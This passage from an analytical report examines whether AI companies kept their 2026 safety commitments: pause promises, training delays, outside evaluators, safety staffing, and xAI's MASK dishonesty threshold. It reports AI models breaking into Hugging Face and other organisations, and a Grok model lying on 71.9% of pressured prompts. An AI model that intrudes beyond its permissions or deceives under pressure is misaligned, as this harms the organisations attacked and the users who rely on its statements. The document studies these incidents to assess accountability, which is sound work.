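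Two of the four developers belong to Alphabet and Meta, which were highly profitable before and after they made their promises, so a recovery from losses can't explain why these two retreated. Their wealth didn't keep their promises in place either, although companies with slack resources might be expected to afford expensive commitments more easily. When profitable and loss-making developers weaken the same kind of promise at about the same time, a pressure on all of them is a better explanation than profit.

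The institute did not measure how far each company had retreated, so profit might still affect the size of the change. The finding also lacks a good comparison group, because Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no published framework to remove a promise from.

Companies were still willing to endorse a pause in principle, which costs them nothing until the others agree. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed one within days of each other in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also said he would support one. According to the institute, each would stop only if several well-funded developers, including some in China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

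### Delays in 2026

#### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage, from November to January. Anthropic would use the time to improve its security and its methods for making models follow human intentions. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

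Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would use up half its lead. He also promised to extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, raises several objections:

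- Outsiders never saw the original start date and can't see when training begins, so they can't confirm the delay.
- Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough.
- The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, as a risk to investors. It presented what was probably the same delay as an act of leadership a month later.
- The products that earn money now arrived on schedule. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November.

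The post still argues that Anthropic changed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors in the prospectus that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

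Anthropic's share price reveals little about the cost. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the index company MSCI was adding them to its global indexes that evening, which forced some funds to buy. Investors had also known about a delay for five weeks.

An earlier delay was probably more expensive. Anthropic held back Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities, from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

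Both delays appear to have cost Anthropic money, but neither resulted from its promise to pause, which it had dropped in February. The company delayed more in 2026 than before, even though it promised less. A researcher who studied only its commitments would have seen a retreat, though its conduct might suggest the opposite.

Anthropic also promised that after training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait at least 14 days before using the model for research on making future models more capable, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. Employees often cannot tell safety research from capability research, and Amodei named no outsider who would check that the company waits, so Anthropic could easily maintain this promise publicly without following it in practice.

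#### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 after its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In late September it halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

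The second decision was probably expensive. OpenAI was spending about two dollars for each dollar it earned, and releasing a new flagship model is one of the main ways it can increase revenue. Cancelling a release also affects a product that is close to earning money, unlike delaying the start of training.

The decision may still have been in OpenAI's commercial interest, because another serious incident so soon after the attack on Hugging Face could have cost it more than the delay.

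Anthropic accepted delays when it was close to breaking even and had large reserves. OpenAI also accepted delays, even though it was making heavy losses and needed money. It is harder to tell whether profitable companies do the same, because a delay to one model matters little to Alphabet's shareholders and might never appear in its accounts.

### Outside evaluators

In his first essay on slowing development, in September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to employees'. OpenAI then made the same promise. This commitment could be costly because evaluators may see trade secrets and publish unwelcome findings.

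According to thezvi, by late November the companies had let evaluators in but had not given them access to everything an employee can see. The newsletter attributes this to the expense and inconvenience of protecting intellectual property, even for a well-meaning company.

Anthropic let METR researchers visit, review internal data and interview staff from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had caused most of the increase. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

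Anthropic partly kept this commitment, and the cost to the company is unclear. The visit began a month before Amodei's essay, so Anthropic had already started part of what it then promised. METR's conclusion appeared two weeks before the listing. It would worry someone concerned about losing control of AI, but it would please many investors.

### Other pressures at the same time

#### Competition

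Competition best explains why the promises to pause weakened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They expected the pressure to come from investors and suppliers of computing power.

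But competition was also fierce in February 2025, when Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That delay lasted about a week, while Karnofsky thought the old policy might eventually require a pause of years. Anthropic seems to have been willing to accept a short delay but not to risk a ruinously long one, as one would expect of a company that values both safety and its competitive position.

#### Security incidents

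The incidents of 2026 explain the pauses better than they explain the weaker promises, because Anthropic had rewritten its policy months before any of the incidents were announced. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations, Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August, and Google reported three on 18 September.

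The incidents also affected both loss-making and profitable developers. If OpenAI and Anthropic paused because of them, their finances may have had little influence on those decisions.

#### Stock listings

A company about to sell shares has reasons both to emphasise risk and to play it down. Securities law encourages it to disclose anything that could hurt investors. Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These pages protect the company from lawsuits but don't commit it to any action.

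Investors also want to hear that a company will grow. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi argues that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic would accept evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The delay disclosed in the prospectus partly contradicts that reading.

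Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 repeatedly fell close to a product launch or financing event, but acknowledges that this does not prove the timing was deliberate. Anthropic released so many models and raised so much money that year that a warning in almost any month would have fallen close to one of these events.

#### New laws

California's S.B. 53 most clearly affected what Anthropic wrote for regulators. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog, found that the framework defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. The company appears to have promised less in the legally enforceable document than in the voluntary one.

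S.B. 53 is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's rewrite of its voluntary policy because the company had already met its legal duty with another document. The law's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

Anthropic supported the California law and similar bills in New York and Illinois, and later called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Its lobbying was not always consistent with this. In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been promoting a draft bill in Congress that would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After criticism, a member of Anthropic's policy team said the company would change that part of the bill. In his November essay, Amodei argued that federal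 law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

### Safety staff and computing power

A company's spending on safety could show how seriously it takes its promises, but developers disclose little about that spending. A Bloomberg columnist asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people worked on safety. When they declined to answer, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai estimated the number from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 people working full time on safety, about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees, according to Mint.

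The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai counted safety staff generously, including temporary fellows and participants in schemes that reward outsiders for finding faults. But it must have missed employees who don't describe their work online. Even if it found only half of the safety staff, the true share would be below 7%.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic objected that the numbers were too low, and again declined to provide their own. Anthropic argued that safety work is part of every key team and that the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks. This is a reasonable objection to counting job titles, since an engineer who makes a model harder to trick may belong to a product team.

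Anthropic accounts for almost a third of the people Glass.ai found. The other three developers have 254 between them, or about 85 each on average. Anthropic appears to support its promises with more people than its average rival does, but this comparison does not show how profits affect staffing, since OpenAI and xAI were also losing money.

Headcount is a poor measure of safety spending because safety research also needs computing power. In 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team and promised 20% of its computing power for safety research. It dissolved the team within a year. OpenAI was still losing a lot of money and needed investors as much as ever, so a reduced need for approval can't explain the decision. A measurable promise that lasts less than a year is close to decoupling, even if OpenAI moved some of the work elsewhere.

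### Thresholds that did not stop a release

xAI provides the clearest case of decoupling. In August 2025 it published a framework with an unusually precise rule. It would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models make statements they have reason to believe are false when someone pressures them to. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time.

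xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for writing code. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do, than in a chatbot. The timing also counts against xAI. The model must have been nearly finished when the company published its rule, so xAI could have written an exception for coding models if it had intended one.

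A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but if the model passed, the figure must be the share of lies. The rule may have led xAI to make the model slightly more honest, or xAI may have adjusted the model until it passed the test, and a single score is not enough to tell which.

OpenAI's case is less clear. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model classed as "High" for cyberattacks. Gallagher reads OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against a model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI acknowledged that it might not have fully met this requirement, but said that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act alone for long periods. It also said it had no reliable way to test for that ability. If OpenAI is right about the wording, the promise restricts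 it very little, because the safeguard depends on a measurement it can't reliably make.

Google had promised new safety evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, then said it had run more. A week after the release, it launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on that model. If Google's second answer is accurate, the company did not break its promise to test, but the public did not have the results while people were using the model.

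Google is highly profitable, while OpenAI and xAI were losing money when they released these models. xAI's lapse is the most serious of the three, but its closest comparison is Anthropic, which was also losing money when it held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet six months earlier.
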